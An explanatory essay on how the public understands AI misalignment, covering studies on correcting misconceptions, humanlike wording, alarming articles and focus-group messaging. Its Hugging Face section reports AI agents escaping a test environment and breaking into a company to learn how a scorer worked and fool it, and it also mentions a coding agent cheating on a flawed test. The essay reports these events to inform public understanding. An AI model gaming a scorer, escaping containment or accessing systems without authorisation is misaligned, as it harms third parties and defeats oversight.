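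Correcting one psychology myth didn't reduce belief in the others. Corbett and Tangen contrast this with experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which talking people out of one conspiracy theory also weakened their belief in others. They suggest that conspiracy theories support each other, while psychology myths are separate mistakes. Lay beliefs about AI also seem to be connected, but whether correcting one weakens another is an open question. Someone might give up the idea that programmers write every aim an AI has and still trust the off switch as much as before.

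People may also fail to use what they have learned. In the experiments in *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts*, readers applied a correction to new texts they read soon afterwards, but not to texts they read after a longer delay. Similarly, someone who understood the coding agent example may not think of it when they read a news story about a chatbot a few days later.

Some people may not have a wrong model to replace. *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023), based on open answers from 195 children, concludes that their misconceptions were "more superficial than profound". Many of the adults who told pollsters that a chatbot looks answers up in a database may also have been guessing. A plain explanation could be enough for people who are guessing, but the man with a theory about programmers needs someone to tell him directly that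 his theory is wrong.

### Letting people train a model themselves

A teacher can let people watch training instead of telling them about it. For *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) built a tool that trains a very small language model in a web browser. Users choose some text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and start the training. The model produces random characters at first and more or less coherent text within minutes.

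The researchers gave the tool as homework to first-year students at a Finnish university, in an introductory computing course that had not yet covered machine learning. Before and after the homework, 162 students explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of mistaken explanations, such as a bad web search or a mistranslation from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

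The study is decent evidence that people can quickly learn that a model's output comes from training. It had no control group, and students who answer the same question twice in a course may work out what their teachers want to hear. But the expected answer is harder to guess from an open question than from a list of options, and the students moved towards an explanation that the homework had shown them.

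The lesson covers only half of what the man in the example needs, because the small model was trained to predict text, without rewards. Students often wrote that the model had too little data or too little training. That was true of the model on their laptops, but someone who applies the same explanation to a coding agent might expect more training to stop the cheating, when it could make the cheating worse. In a second exercise, students could reward a small agent for passing a flawed test and watch what it learns.

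### Humanlike wording and alarming articles

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports an experiment, run between January and May 2026 with 815 people in the United States, that tested whether saying a chatbot "thinks" or "decides" gives people the idea that AI has a mind. Critics of AI coverage often complain about such wording. If it did have this effect, writers could improve the public's understanding just by choosing different verbs.

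Most participants read seven or eight pages of article excerpts between two sets of questions. The excerpts explained either language models or recommendation systems, in humanlike or plainer wording. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the plainer one that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The study excluded people who failed a reading test.

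The researchers compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how well the results fit each of two possibilities:

```
Bayes factor = chance of these results if the wording has an effect
               / chance of these results if it has no effect
```

A factor well above 1 is evidence for an effect, and one well below 1 is evidence against it. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including views on losing control of AI, and were inconclusive on the other. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* acknowledges that years of exposure to such wording might still have an effect that one session can't show. Even so, changing the verbs in an article is unlikely to improve a reader's understanding much.

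Telling people what kind of thing a chatbot is may matter more. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants saw language models presented as companions, and others saw them presented as machines or tools. The companion messages made people more willing to say the models have mental capacities, such as intentions. This might help someone accept that an AI can have aims, though people probably expect a companion's aims to be kind.

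Another 97 participants in the wording experiment read alarming articles instead, including a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably (Bayes factor about 147,000) and were less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). The results on loss of control were inconclusive, although one of the statements was about people becoming unable to turn off advanced AI. Views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed.

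The articles made people more pessimistic about AI without clearly changing what they believed about control. With only 97 readers, a modest change could have gone undetected. The result on safety testing is also weaker than the Bayes factor suggests, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading. If the second set was more likely to elicit doubt, confidence would have fallen even if the articles had no effect. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

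After reading the alarming articles, people also described a chatbot's conversation in somewhat more humanlike terms. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but its Bayes factor was only 2.7, about the same as one they call weak elsewhere. If the effect is real, frightening people about AI may push some of them towards thinking of it as a conscious villain.

Frightening scenarios can also leave people feeling helpless. Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, interviewed 13 people and asked them to imagine disasters such as a huge cyberattack that disrupts daily life. They measured attitudes before and after. Many participants felt powerless and saw the rise of AI as inevitable. The study was exploratory and had no control group, and the researchers used only bad scenarios, to provoke strong feelings. They were looking for "risk denial", a bias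 that leads people to play down dangers. But a person who plays down a danger may believe that programmers can fix it, and explaining how AI is trained would help that person more than frightening them.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21 and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police without knowing whose models were responsible.

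The first explanation was that the AI agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. On August 26 two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a different account. As Forlini reports, the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI adds that the scorer in its own version of the test never checked how an agent had got its answer, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

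The incident is a better example of misalignment than most films are. OpenAI found that attempts to get round the rules had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced them. Difficulty seems to have mattered, as in the invented example of the cheating agent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The models were also able to break in, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that they had. The harm was limited, so the incident wasn't a catastrophe, but it shows people most of the steps that could lead to one.

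It also shows where the idea of a literal-minded computer is inadequate. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution. Clearer instructions might have helped, but the agent had evidently recognized that it might be breaking the rules.

### What the focus groups heard

The news came out just as Engagious was running dial tests of messages about AI, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. It held groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29, and again on August 13 and 20.

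In July, warnings from company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei failed to convince conservatives, though liberals found them fairly convincing. In August, a simple account of the Hugging Face incident replaced the warnings, and dangers that had seemed far-fetched now seemed plausible. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

A warning persuades only people who trust the person giving it. Someone who thinks programmers control AI can dismiss an executive's warning as salesmanship, but has to explain a real case of a model escaping. An experiment on a different subject also found real examples persuasive. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 people whether future AI and robots should have various legal rights, and then corrected some common misconceptions about the idea. The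 most effective correction gave examples of nonhuman entities that already have legal rights, such as companies. Support rose for all ten rights that people had at first opposed, including a "right to life" that would stop anyone turning an AI off.

The focus groups are much weaker evidence than that experiment. They had no control group, and the August script included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have made people who would have raised that objection less resistant. The script also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. The August participants might have been easier to convince for other reasons, although the difference was apparently large.

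The groups also tested whether people were persuaded, not whether they understood. Engagious' summary of the incident begins after the training has finished, and people can fit it to whatever they already believed:

| Existing belief | How the incident could fit it |
| --- | --- |
| AI does only what people program it to do | It was a hacking test, so they told it to hack |
| A dangerous AI would be conscious and hate us | It lied and broke in, so it must be malicious |
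| AI is a tool that is dangerous in bad hands | A reckless company turned down the safeguards |

The first and third readings are partly right. OpenAI had asked the models to attack software, though not Hugging Face's. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told Booth that the test environment wasn't truly sealed off, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. People who accept any of these readings could leave a focus group much more worried but no closer to understanding misalignment.

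The corrected account might have taught the groups more, but it came out six days after the last one met. It describes an agent that broke into a company to fool a scorer. Nobody had told the agent to do that, and its behavior is hard to explain as hatred. Listeners would also naturally ask why a score would matter so much to an AI, and a speaker could answer by explaining how rewards work in training.

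Participants in the July groups backed all six safety policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis. Conservatives were reluctant to support regulation in general but more receptive to specific measures. Some liberals in August doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

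A kill switch is popular partly because it makes sense under almost any belief about AI. People who blame programmers can want one for bugs, people who fear criminals can want one for stolen systems, and people who expect AI to become conscious can want one for when it does. People with these beliefs may be satisfied once the switch exists. Someone who understands misalignment would also ask who is watching for trouble, because at OpenAI it took about a week for anyone to discover that there was something to switch off.
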